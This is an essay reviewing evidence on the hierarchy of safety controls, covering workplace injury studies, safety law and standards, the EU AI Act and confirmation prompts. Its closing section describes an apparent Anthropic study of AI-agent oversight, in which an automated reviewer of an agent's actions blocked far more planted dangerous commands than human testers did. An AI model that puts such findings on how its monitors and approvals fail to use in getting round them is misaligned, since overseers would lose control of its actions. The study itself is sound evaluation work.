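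Raheemy and colleagues accept the criticism and call for research to validate or replace the hierarchy. They report that Barnett's 2020 survey of 66 publications found 21 versions of it, but elsewhere in their review they put the count at more than 66. The lower count is more likely to be right because they give it with a fuller description of the survey. They also cite a finding that nobody had examined whether the controls used against fatal risks in construction are reliable or sufficient.

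The ranking can be correct even though people settled it by consensus. Safety professionals may have learned it from experience, and warnings can fail at many stages, which is a reason to expect them to rank below design changes. But testing the ranking requires counting injuries.

### The Campbell review

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is a review published by the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of social programs. The reviewers searched for studies up to July 2015 and included 100, which covered 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies assigned people or workplaces at random, 30 compared groups before and after a change without random assignment, and 54 tracked injuries over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate.

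The table gives their results for short follow-up periods, mostly a year or less. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer injuries with the intervention. When injuries are rare, a ratio of 0.28 means roughly 72% fewer. If the range in the last column includes 1, the intervention may have had no effect.

| Approach | Odds ratio for injury | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training (soldiers) | 1.04 | 0.75–1.44 |
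| Teaching | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |
| Inspections by a government agency | 0.86 | 0.77–0.95 |
| Group discussion and counseling | 0.67 | 0.38–1.21 |
| Programs combining measures for individuals and for the organization | 0.62 | 0.40–0.96 |
| Engineering controls | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 |

Engineering controls did best by a wide margin, and every combined program in the fifth row that was tested in a controlled study included an engineering control. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with the hierarchy.

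The figure of 0.28 is less reliable than it looks because it combines only two studies. In one, hospitals introduced better containers for discarding needles and other sharp instruments, and in the other, young workers got a safer knife for opening boxes. Most of the effect comes from the container study, but its odds ratio of 0.18 covers only injuries associated with the containers. The odds ratio for all sharps injuries was 0.85, which would make sense if containers had been involved in slightly less than a fifth of the injuries and the new ones prevented most of those.

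The narrow count is right for judging the container, but the wider count is fairer for comparing the two approaches, because many of the training and behavior programs in the review aimed to reduce all injuries at a workplace. With the wider count, the same calculation gives a combined ratio of about 0.84 for engineering controls, which is no better than the ratio for inspections.

Similar mismatches can occur whenever researchers compare a device with a general program. Suppose one machine causes 5% of a factory's injuries. A perfect guard would eliminate that machine's injuries and seem completely effective. A training course that reduced every kind of injury by 10% would seem much less effective, although it would prevent twice as many injuries.

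### The same hazard at two levels

A fairer test compares two levels of control against the same hazard. The studies that Dyreborg and colleagues collected allow three such comparisons.

| Hazard | Training or discussion | Safer equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in West Virginia | 8 hours of training for company representatives, plus site visits and incentives: 1.00 (0.44–2.27) | Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws: 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |
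| Knives for opening boxes | 15-minute training sessions: 0.91 (0.39–2.12) | A safer knife: 0.51 (0.19–1.37) |
| Injection needles on hospital wards | A one-hour session with slides and discussion: 0.45 (0.15–1.31) | Needles with a safety device: 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |

The clearest result comes from logging, where machines called feller-bunchers do some of the most hazardous work that loggers otherwise do with a chainsaw. At companies that bought them, injuries fell by roughly three quarters compared with the rest of their state's logging industry, while a training program made no measurable difference. However, companies chose whether to buy the machines. Those that did may have had more money or easier terrain, either of which could have made their work safer anyway.

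The knife study points the same way, but it was too small to show that either measure worked. In the needle study, a randomized trial, the discussion session did better than the safer needle, but the ranges for the two overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The trial is therefore only weak evidence against the hierarchy, and it doesn't support it.

### The decision to use

Dyreborg and colleagues explain the success of engineering controls by whether they require a "decision to use", a choice someone must make each time for the control to protect anyone. A logger in the cab of a feller-buncher doesn't have to choose protection before each tree, but a nurse with a safety needle in one drawer and an ordinary needle in another has to choose the safer one for every patient.

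A used needle that pricks a health worker may transmit a disease such as hepatitis. These needlestick injuries offer a way to check this explanation, because some hospitals removed the old needle devices when they introduced safer ones, while others left both in use.

| What the hospital introduced | Old devices | Needlestick injuries compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A winged ("butterfly") needle with a safety device | Removed | 0.20 (0.07–0.55) |
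| Safety devices in place of conventional needles | Removed | 0.49 (0.43–0.56) |
| A blood-drawing needle with a sheath that the worker had to trigger, plus a campaign and training | Removed | 0.62 (0.51–0.75) |
| Safety syringes and needle-free intravenous lines | Still available | 0.78 (0.65–0.93) |

The improvements fall in the order the explanation predicts. The smallest came at the Texas hospital where staff could still pick up an old device. The next smallest came where staff had no choice of needle but still had to trigger the sheath. As with the potassium chloride ampoules, part of the benefit seems to come from removing the old item, as well as from supplying a better one.

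Four studies are too few to settle the matter, though. They took place in different hospitals with different devices, and injuries of all kinds were already falling at the hospital with the sheathed needle. A hospital that removes the old stock may also do more to prevent needlesticks in other ways.

A French trial came closer to a direct test by comparing an ordinary catheter with two safety catheters, one with a safety device that the worker activates and one with a device that works automatically. Both safety catheters exposed staff to less blood than the ordinary one, and the automatic type was best at preventing splashes. But the researchers didn't report how many staff took part, so Dyreborg and colleagues could not calculate the size of the difference.

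Dyreborg and colleagues report mixed statistics on whether passive engineering controls, which need no action by the worker, work better than active ones. In the controlled studies, passive controls had an odds ratio of 0.31. In the studies that tracked injuries over time, the ratio was 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones. These last two figures show no advantage for passive controls, although Dyreborg and colleagues read them as a sign of one. The range for active controls is 0.30 to 1.01, so they could be much better than passive ones or have no effect.

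I think the explanation is probably right, mainly because it fits how guards, ampoules and shift locks work. The pooled numbers support it less strongly than the review's summary suggests.

### Training or safer needles

In 2015 Lukman Tarigan and colleagues combined studies of needlestick prevention. Injuries fell by 34% with training alone (uncertainty range 11% to 50%), by 49% with safer devices alone (36% to 60%) and by 62% with both. The order matches the hierarchy, but the gap between training and devices is modest and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

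If training alone leaves 66% of the injuries and devices alone leave 51%, and each works equally well with or without the other, together they should leave about 34%. The combined result in the studies was close, at 38%. Training therefore seems to prevent some injuries that the devices don't, perhaps because it also covers habits such as recapping used needles.

Most studies of this kind compare injuries before and after a change, so anything else that changed at the same time can distort the result. Hospitals usually train staff to use a new device, so "devices alone" often includes some training. Health workers also don't report every needlestick. A training campaign can encourage them to report more, which would make training look less effective than it is.

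Two American laws allow a larger-scale comparison. One required health care employers to adopt safer devices, and needlestick injuries fell afterward (odds ratio 0.68, range 0.66 to 0.70). The other required training for workers at surface mines. Permanently disabling injuries fell by about 40% afterward, but injuries of other severities didn't follow the same pattern, so Dyreborg and colleagues doubt that the training was responsible. They regard the needlestick result as the most clear-cut in their group of studies on legislation. That law prescribed an engineering solution to a narrow problem.

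### Child-resistant cigarette lighters

Disposable lighters are a rare case in which manufacturers tried a warning and then a redesign against the same hazard. Adults did not follow the instruction to keep lighters away from children, and In Compliance Magazine reports serious injuries and several deaths among children who played with them. In 1994 an American safety standard began to require a mechanism that at least 85% of children aged about four could not operate in a test.

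In a study published in 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission compared fires that children had started with lighters before and after the standard. Children under five had started 71% of these fires before the standard and 48% afterward.

Older children serve as a comparison group because the standard was designed to stop younger ones. For every 100 fires that older children started, children under five started about 245 before the standard and about 92 afterward, a drop of roughly 60%. A general trend such as a decline in smoking can't easily explain this, since fewer lighters in the home should reduce fires in both age groups. If the new mechanism also stopped some older children, the true effect was larger.

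The warning stayed on the lighters, so the comparison measures what the redesign added to the warning's effect. Nobody knows how many fires there would have been without the warning, which may have persuaded some parents to put their lighters out of reach. Parents may also have become less careful once they knew the lighters were child-resistant, but if so, the redesign achieved its result despite that.

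The new lighter is also far from childproof. The test allows up to 15% of the children to light it, and a child at home has more time to practice. Even so, it greatly reduced a kind of fire that had continued for years despite a warning, without requiring parents to remember anything. It mainly inconveniences adult smokers, who find it harder to use.

### When the hazard is part of the task

Reformers often urge hospitals to copy safety methods from aviation and nuclear energy, including the hierarchy of controls. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (2018), a qualitative study, Elisa Liberati and colleagues argue that the ranking transfers poorly to work in which the hazard is part of the task. A factory can enclose a blade because nobody needs to touch it while it spins, but a surgeon has to cut the patient, and effective drugs are often strong enough to cause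 harm.

This objection could mean that the upper levels of the hierarchy are often unavailable in health care, or that they are available but don't work better there. The first claim is convincing for much of health care. No design change removes the danger of stopping a patient's blood thinner too early or continuing it too long, because the safe choice depends on the patient. A system that blocked either choice would sometimes prevent the right treatment, as the antibiotic alert in Pennsylvania did.

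The second claim is harder to defend. Much of the best evidence for engineering controls comes from hospitals, including studies of needles and disposal containers. In another example, three nursing facilities installed ceiling lifts to move patients, and muscle and joint injuries among staff then fell by 44% over four years.

These examples mostly concern hazards to staff, which are easier to separate from the task. A needle has to be sharp in the patient's vein, but it doesn't have to stay exposed afterward, so a sheath can cover it without interfering with the treatment. Hazards to patients are more often part of the treatment. Some can still be separated, as when hospitals took concentrated potassium chloride off the wards and supplied it ready-diluted.

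So the objection applies only to tasks where the same action is right in one case and harmful in another, in health care or elsewhere. A qualitative study can explain why staff struggle to find a strong control for such a task, but only a comparison of outcomes could show that a weaker control protects patients better.

### Neighboring levels and badly built controls

The evidence supports the broad order when a design change can separate the hazard from the task. Changing the equipment then usually prevents more injuries than teaching people to be careful with it. The logging machines and the lighters are the strongest examples. The evidence is much weaker on whether each level of the hierarchy works better than the one just below it.

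The review by Dyreborg and colleagues provides almost no test of the ranking among the top three levels, because it puts elimination, substitution and engineering controls in one group. At the lower levels, it includes only one study of what the review calls administrative controls, a crime prevention program for small liquor stores that changed their cash handling, lighting and signs. It has no category for warning signs or alarms, so it can't show whether a warning is better or worse than a rule.

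Some of the engineering controls in the review would count as PPE in the NIOSH hierarchy, which ranks PPE last. One is a second pair of surgical gloves, which reduced the odds that a perforation would expose the surgeon to the patient's blood by about two thirds. Another is a new protective uniform for New York City firefighters, after which leg burns fell by a similar amount. Head burns, which the uniform could not have affected, fell by 40% in the same period, so part of the drop in leg burns probably had another cause. Still, these results are about as good as those for many machines and devices.

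Protective gear had an even larger effect at a metalworking company in Norway. The company made eye protection compulsory and fired workers who still broke the rule after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, a drop of 93%, and stayed low for ten years. This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, and few employers would enforce a rule so harshly. But it suggests that, even with protective gear, strict enforcement can leave workers much less choice about whether to use it.

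Results can also differ widely within a level. In a study at Televerket, the Swedish state telephone company, researchers tried four ways to reduce road accidents among its drivers and followed the drivers for about two years. All four aimed to change the drivers' behavior rather than their vehicles.

- A safety campaign with meetings, films and pamphlets had an odds ratio of 1.39, meaning more accidents, though this could be chance.
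- A group bonus, which shrank with every accident and paid for something like a party at the end of the year, had a ratio of 0.72.
- Almost eight hours of practical driver training had a ratio of 0.60.
- Three one-hour discussions, in which drivers talked about road safety problems and what to do about them, had a ratio of 0.53.

The bonus gave drivers a reason to hide small accidents, and the discussions may have affected reporting too. The company had also promised to follow up on the drivers' suggestions, so the discussions, unlike the pamphlets, may have led to practical improvements. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the review's statement that training is not effective without other measures. Practical training in a specific skill may be effective even if a general lecture is not.

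Supervisors can also reduce injuries. When researchers changed how supervisors at an industrial plant dealt with safety, the odds of minor injuries fell by 75% compared with a control group, as large an effect as that of the logging machines. However, the study covered only minor injuries over a short period, and the effect lasts only as long as the supervisors keep up the changes.

There is less evidence on deaths than on injuries, because deaths are too rare for most studies to detect a change. Deaths in trench collapses fell by nearly half after new American rules for construction, but construction deaths were also falling in general. Another American rule requires workers to cut off a machine's power and lock the switch before each repair. The lock is a physical barrier, but it depends on someone putting it on every time. After adjusting for other trends, researchers found no drop in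 deaths from machinery in manufacturing (an odds ratio of 1.05), possibly because few companies complied.

A highly ranked control can also fail if people find it awkward to use. A medical center and a community hospital both bought mobile lifts so that staff would not have to move patients by hand, but few staff used them. Injuries barely changed at the medical center, with a ratio of 1.01. They dropped immediately at the community hospital, which is suspicious given how little the lifts were used. That hospital had begun to charge each unit for its own work injuries, and Dyreborg and colleagues suspect that staff were just reporting fewer of them.

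## How law and standards decide which level is enough

The hierarchy of controls ranks the measures an engineer should try, but it does not specify when a warning is enough. With unlimited money and time, engineers could design out many hazards that they now only warn about. A law or standard that adopts the ranking therefore has to limit the duty to design out hazards, and most do so with a word such as "reasonable" or "feasible".

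### Workplace law in Europe

The EU's Framework Directive on safety at work (89/391/EEC) requires member states to impose safety duties on nearly all employers. Article 6, in EUR-Lex's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), lists nine principles of prevention:

1. Avoid risks.
2. Evaluate the risks that cannot be avoided.
3. Combat risks at the source.
4. Adapt the work to the individual.
5. Adapt to technical progress.
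6. Replace the dangerous with the non-dangerous or less dangerous.
7. Develop a coherent overall prevention policy.
8. Give collective protection priority over individual protection.
9. Give workers appropriate instructions.

The list resembles the hierarchy, with avoidance first and instructions last, but it is not a strict ranking. Substitution comes sixth, and one item, a prevention policy, isn't a level of control. Only the eighth principle explicitly sets a priority. It puts collective protection before individual protection, so an employer should, for example, ventilate a workshop before relying on respirators.

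The phrases that limit the employer's duty are "measures necessary", which describes what the employer must take, and "risks which cannot be avoided". Neither mentions cost, and *89/391/EEC*, a summary by iTeh Standards, reports that economic considerations should not override safety under the directive. Member states may relieve employers of responsibility only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. Workers must follow their instructions and leave safety devices connected, but these obligations don't reduce the employer's responsibility, so employers can't shift the duty by issuing instructions.

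Britain nevertheless let employers weigh cost against risk while it was an EU member. Its Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had explained in a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The European Commission argued that the British wording fell short of the directive, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the Commission had not proved this.

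### Machines and military equipment

ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, has a three-step method. The designer first makes the machine inherently safe, then adds guards and other protective devices, and finally provides information for use, such as warnings and a manual. The steps come in this order because, according to an earlier edition (ISO, 2003), built-in measures are likely to remain effective, whereas even good safeguards may fail or be violated, and users may not follow the information.

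The designer moves from the first step to the second when design measures "are not sufficient". The 2010 edition calls for "adequate risk reduction", which it defines as at least meeting legal requirements, taking the state of the art into account. In the EU, those requirements have come from the Machinery Directive, which, as the safety equipment maker Pilz explains in *Principles for the safe design of machinery*, requires protective measures in a set order of priority. Neither text sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk. The required level can rise as the state of the art advances, since it is hard to call a guard impractical when most competitors fit it.

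The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the safety standard for American weapons and other military systems, has five steps:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices.
4. Provide warning devices, such as an alarm that detects a dangerous condition.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and PPE.

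A program may generally move down a step when higher-ranked measures are "not feasible" or don't reduce the risk enough. It has to reach the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so the standard allows for cost much more explicitly than the European directive does. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The limit therefore depends on a particular official's decision rather than a fixed amount of risk.

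The standard makes it harder for that official to settle for a sign. Programs should avoid relying on the fifth step alone if an accident could cause death, permanent disability, the hospitalization of three people or a loss of at least $1 million. The scoring system also limits how far training and warnings can lower a risk rating. For example, the risk of a fatal accident is rated "high" if the accident is likely to happen at some point in a vehicle's life. If training makes the accident unlikely but still possible, the rating falls to "serious", and if the accident becomes so improbable that nobody expects it, to "medium". Only removing the hazard changes the rating to "eliminated". The users' representative must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

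For software, the standard bases the level of review on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The most demanding reviews, which include analysis of the code itself, apply to software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing else can prevent an accident. The standard doesn't rely on a probability of failure, because that can't be estimated from past data. This avoids the kind of unsupported figure that the Therac-25's manufacturer put in its safety analysis.

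### Product liability in American courts

An American manufacturer may learn whether a warning was enough only when an injured customer sues. Many courts rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that is not itself binding. According to the passage quoted in *In Compliance Magazine*, a manufacturer must choose a safer design over a warning when the design "can reasonably be implemented" and the warning would leave significant risk. The jury decides whether the design could reasonably have been implemented.

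Massachusetts's highest court held in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978) that a designer cannot escape liability by giving a warning if "a slight change in design" would prevent serious injury. The case involved a worker injured by a garbage truck. The court thought the burden of preventing such injuries was better placed on the manufacturer than on each user.

Laughery and Wogalter describe a turkey fryer that fits this phrase well. A pot of hot oil stands on a three-legged base that can tip over if bumped, and the manual includes advice to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base would make it more stable at little cost.

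Gas water heaters were a harder case because many of the possible design changes were expensive. Some trial courts had held the manufacturer liable for not warning customers about the pilot light, which was hard to see, and not telling them to keep gasoline away from it. A manufacturer could respond to such a ruling cheaply by adding a label. The industry backed its labels with an education program and did not decide to enclose the pilot light until four years later. The whole effort took 17 years and cost millions of dollars.

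The lawyer describing the case finds this frustrating, since the accidents began with spilled gasoline rather than a fault in the heater. But once the industry knew that people spilled gasoline near heaters, it was in a better position than any homeowner to separate the vapor from the flame. The later redesign shows that a change once considered too expensive can become affordable, so a company should revisit that judgment, though it doesn't prove that an affordable redesign existed when the labels came out.

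Laughery and Wogalter give the usual rule of thumb that a manufacturer should adopt a safer design if it is "technologically and economically feasible". In their view, limiting how far a car seat reclines would apparently meet this test. Car makers chose a warning instead, partly because they believed customers wanted the reclining feature.

An interlock would only stop customers from lying back while the car is moving, which is when reclining is dangerous. Their wish to do so would be a better reason for keeping the hazard if they understood it, but Laughery and Wogalter cite studies in which most people were unaware of the danger until someone pointed it out. A belt that also worked in the reclined position might give customers what they want and still follow the rule of thumb.

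Regulators can spare juries some of these arguments by setting a specific requirement. The American standard for cigarette lighters did this with its test on young children, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission required lawn mower manufacturers to add guards that keep hands away from the blades. *In Compliance Magazine* calls the guards extremely costly but arguably more effective than warnings alone.

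### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar order to "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and software for listed purposes such as screening job applicants. Article 9(5), in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 9*, gives the provider, usually the company that develops the system, three kinds of measures:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible".
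2. Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that cannot be eliminated.
3. Provide information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organizations that use the system.

A provider of software that ranks job applicants might first remove data that reveals an applicant's health, then add a check that sends unusual rejections to a recruiter, and finally tell employers which kinds of résumé the software handles badly.

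Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't set a numerical limit or specify who decides, so the provider judges this first and the authorities may later disagree. The duty covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024) objected that this left no room for considering cost and was unworkable, and argued for a standard of reasonableness. The final wording, "technically feasible", is softer but doesn't mention cost either. In an invented case, the choice of phrase could decide whether a provider must make a design change that would cost 2 million euros and prevent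 harm valued at 1.2 million.

| Limit on the duty | Where it comes from | Is the change required? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits must exceed costs | One common reading of "reasonable" in American product liability | No |
| "Within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance" | MIL-STD-882E | Depends on the program's limits and what the responsible official will accept |
| Cost must not be grossly disproportionate | British workplace law | Probably, since the cost is only 1.7 times the benefit |
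| "As far as possible" | The 2021 proposal for the AI Act | Yes |
| "In as far as technically feasible" | The final AI Act | Yes, if the phrase is read alone |

The last answer is uncertain because other parts of Article 9 refer to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate and to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. A company could argue that both phrases let it consider cost. That reading seems more plausible than one that requires any expense for any small gain, but the courts have not had to decide because the article does not yet apply.

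The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027, for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The EU's machinery regulation will cover AI in machinery instead, with corresponding requirements due by the later date. The EU cited the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have little official guidance on what counts as "technically feasible".

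Systems on the market before these dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This exemption could discourage redesign, because a provider can avoid the duty to make an old system safer by leaving its design unchanged.

### What organizations choose

A law or standard that prefers design changes has little effect if nobody proposes one. Behm and Powell (2014), in *SH&E Problem Solving*, examined 249 incident investigations from seven organizations. About 88% of the reports recommended an administrative control such as training or a new procedure. Only 16% recommended elimination, substitution or an engineering control.

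The study compared reports from 2006 and earlier with reports from 2008 onward, after the Z10 standard and NIOSH's Prevention through Design program had promoted the hierarchy. Recommendations to eliminate the hazard rose from 3 of 139 reports to 12 of 110. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few cases, one or two organizations could account for most of it. The share of reports recommending any of the top three levels rose from 14% to 20%, which could easily be due to chance.

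These figures don't prove that the organizations ignored better options, because Behm and Powell did not check whether a design change was feasible in each case. They also didn't check whether anyone carried out the recommendations. The organizations were not a random sample, and some companies declined to share their reports, often on the advice of lawyers or managers.

Two earlier studies that Behm and Powell cite suggest that the choice of control depends partly on the setting. In a review of 60 articles on health care, 80% of the proposed solutions were administrative controls or PPE, and only 1.5% were elimination or substitution. In 63 investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, inherently safer design made up 36% of the examples and procedures 42%. The board investigates major chemical accidents, for which a costly redesign is easier to justify. It is also a federal agency, independent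 of the company, whereas Kletz observed that a company's own investigators usually want to get the plant running again.

Behm and Powell suggest that safety staff recommend training and procedures because those are what they can change. Engineers and senior managers control the design, and may not involve safety staff until after construction. In one report, a worker slipped while climbing down a ladder from an electrical panel and hurt a forearm. The only recommendation was to train the worker in using ladders, and the report did not address why the panel was so high. Moving it might have cost too much, but recording the question could have helped the designers of the next building. MIL-STD-882E requires programs to record the measures they identified as well as the ones they selected. Under such a rule, a later reviewer could see whether anyone had considered moving the panel.

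## Confirmation prompts and where they rank

Accident investigators often settle for more training because it is cheap and doesn't require changing the equipment. A similar remedy in software is the confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve an action just before it runs. A programmer can add "Are you sure you want to delete these files?" in a few minutes, but the program can still delete them.

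### An interlock that opens with a click

A confirmation prompt stops an action, as an interlock does, so files aren't deleted until somebody answers. Wayne therefore counts the prompt as an engineering control, though a famously "weak" one. A developer who often runs a deletion script on a practice database gets into the habit of pressing "y", and still has that habit when the script runs on the live database.

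A confirmation prompt is weaker than an interlock because a click is enough to get past it. A lathe's interlock keeps the machine from running until the door is closed, and a car's shift lock keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake. A deletion prompt takes the same click whether the files are junk or the only copy of a year's accounts, and the program cannot tell whether the person read the question.

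A prompt has to pass the same stages as any other warning before someone clicks No. It also fails Hallowell's requirement that a direct control still work when someone makes an unintentional error, because people can click through a prompt without thinking, which is the very error it should catch. It therefore makes more sense to class a prompt as a warning that adds a pause, much as OSHA classes computer messages.

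The pause is still useful because it shows the person the message at the right moment and blocks the action unless someone answers. Designers can also require more than a click, such as making the developer type the database's full name. Wayne reports a long argument over whether this requirement is an engineering control or an administrative one.

### Why people stop reading prompts

One reason confirmation prompts rank low is habituation. When a prompt appears dozens of times a day and clicking Yes is nearly always harmless, users tend to click it without reading, much as Therac-25 operators got used to the machine's routine pauses.

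Dangerous requests are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It can affect even someone who still looks at every image, because people tend to give up searching sooner after a long run of empty images. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

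The effect can be much worse when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, birds and clothing. Half of them could press a key to take back their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people without this key missed 31% of the tools, and those with it missed 10%. Many people had apparently seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong button. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*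 (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues stopped 60 people at intervals to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses.

The explanations call for different remedies. An undo button helps someone who clicked too fast, but not someone whose mind was elsewhere, because that person hasn't noticed the mistake. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before answering and filming people while they searched. They had more success when they mixed 50 test images, each containing a target, into 250 ordinary ones and told people afterward whether they had found it. People also found more of the real targets. The test images had raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the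 ones in the test images.

Airports already insert fake weapons into images of real luggage, and a software company could plant fake dangerous commands among its developers' prompts. But the fakes would add more prompts and would mostly prepare developers for commands that looked like them. Reading a command also takes more knowledge than spotting a wrench among toys, so the percentages from these experiments don't apply to prompts, although the direction of the effect probably does.

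### Browser warnings

Some on-screen warnings work well. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to users who shared their data. Each warning filled the page but let the user continue to the website. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
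| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the certificate that proves the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The warnings in the first two rows were almost always right. Certificate warnings often appear because a harmless site has been set up badly, so users had good reason to doubt them. Chrome's users also clicked through the most common certificate error more often than the others (82%, compared with 57% for an expired certificate) and did so faster. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. Of the users who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds.

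Part of the gap between the browsers may arise because Firefox could store a user's decision about a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at each visit. Someone who visited the same faulty site nine times could therefore add one click-through to Firefox's total but nine to Chrome's.

Extra clicks did not seem to deter users. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about harmful software and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users got past it more often. This is not a clean test, because the two browsers may attract different kinds of users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that any further clicks just carry it out. If so, following "Are you sure?" with "Are you really sure?" adds little. Changing how a warning looks can do more. When Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people toward the safe choice, the share who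 heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

### Clicking compared with re-entering the patient's identity

Clinicians who order drugs and tests by computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open. In a hospital trial reported in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) compared a one-click confirmation with a more demanding check. They randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, another group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen.

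| Before ordering | Odds of a wrong-patient order, compared with no check | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the identity | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Re-enter the identity | 0.60 | 0.50–0.71 |

Re-entry prevented more than twice as many errors as the click did. The researchers counted an error when a clinician withdrew an order within ten minutes of placing it and then placed it for another patient within the next ten. An earlier check had confirmed 76% of such cases as real mix-ups. The method misses mistakes the clinician never noticed, so the trial measured near misses, not injuries.

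Adelman and colleagues found that re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session. In a later project, *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), it at first added about 6 seconds and reduced near misses by 35%. The hospitals Adelman and colleagues studied had about 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. If every session there contained a single order, re-entry would take about 183 hours of clinicians' time per 100,000 orders and prevent about 24 errors, or nearly 8 hours per error prevented. With several orders per session, it would take less time per error prevented.

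Re-entry is only partly a forcing function, although the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls it one in its summary of the trial by Adelman and colleagues. A clinician in the wrong record can copy the initials from the screen and pass the check without thinking about who the patient is.

A barcode scan at the bedside comes closer to a true interlock because it compares the record with the patient's wristband. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that American guidance now recommends this kind of electronic identification. In one analysis, facilities that used it had less than a third as many cases of blood in the wrong patient's tube as facilities that checked by hand. But staff sometimes scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, much as machine operators bypass a door switch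 by leaving a spare metal tongue in it.

The same guidance dropped its advice to limit clinicians to one open record at a time. A randomized trial had found that the limit did not reduce errors, and some clinicians got around it by using colleagues' log-ins. A hard restriction is therefore not necessarily better than a prompt if it blocks something people need for their work and does not address the cause of the error.

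### The study of 1,053 testers

AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as running commands on a programmer's computer, have greatly increased the number of prompts that some people face. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long requested approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a second AI model that reviews each action would replace most of these prompts by default for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

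For the main study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%).

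Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so a tester and the check together would have stopped 943. If the testers' failures had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16. Perhaps the commands that the check missed were also hard for people to recognize. This overlap resembles common-cause failure in a pair of contactors, and it makes human approval a poor backup for the check.

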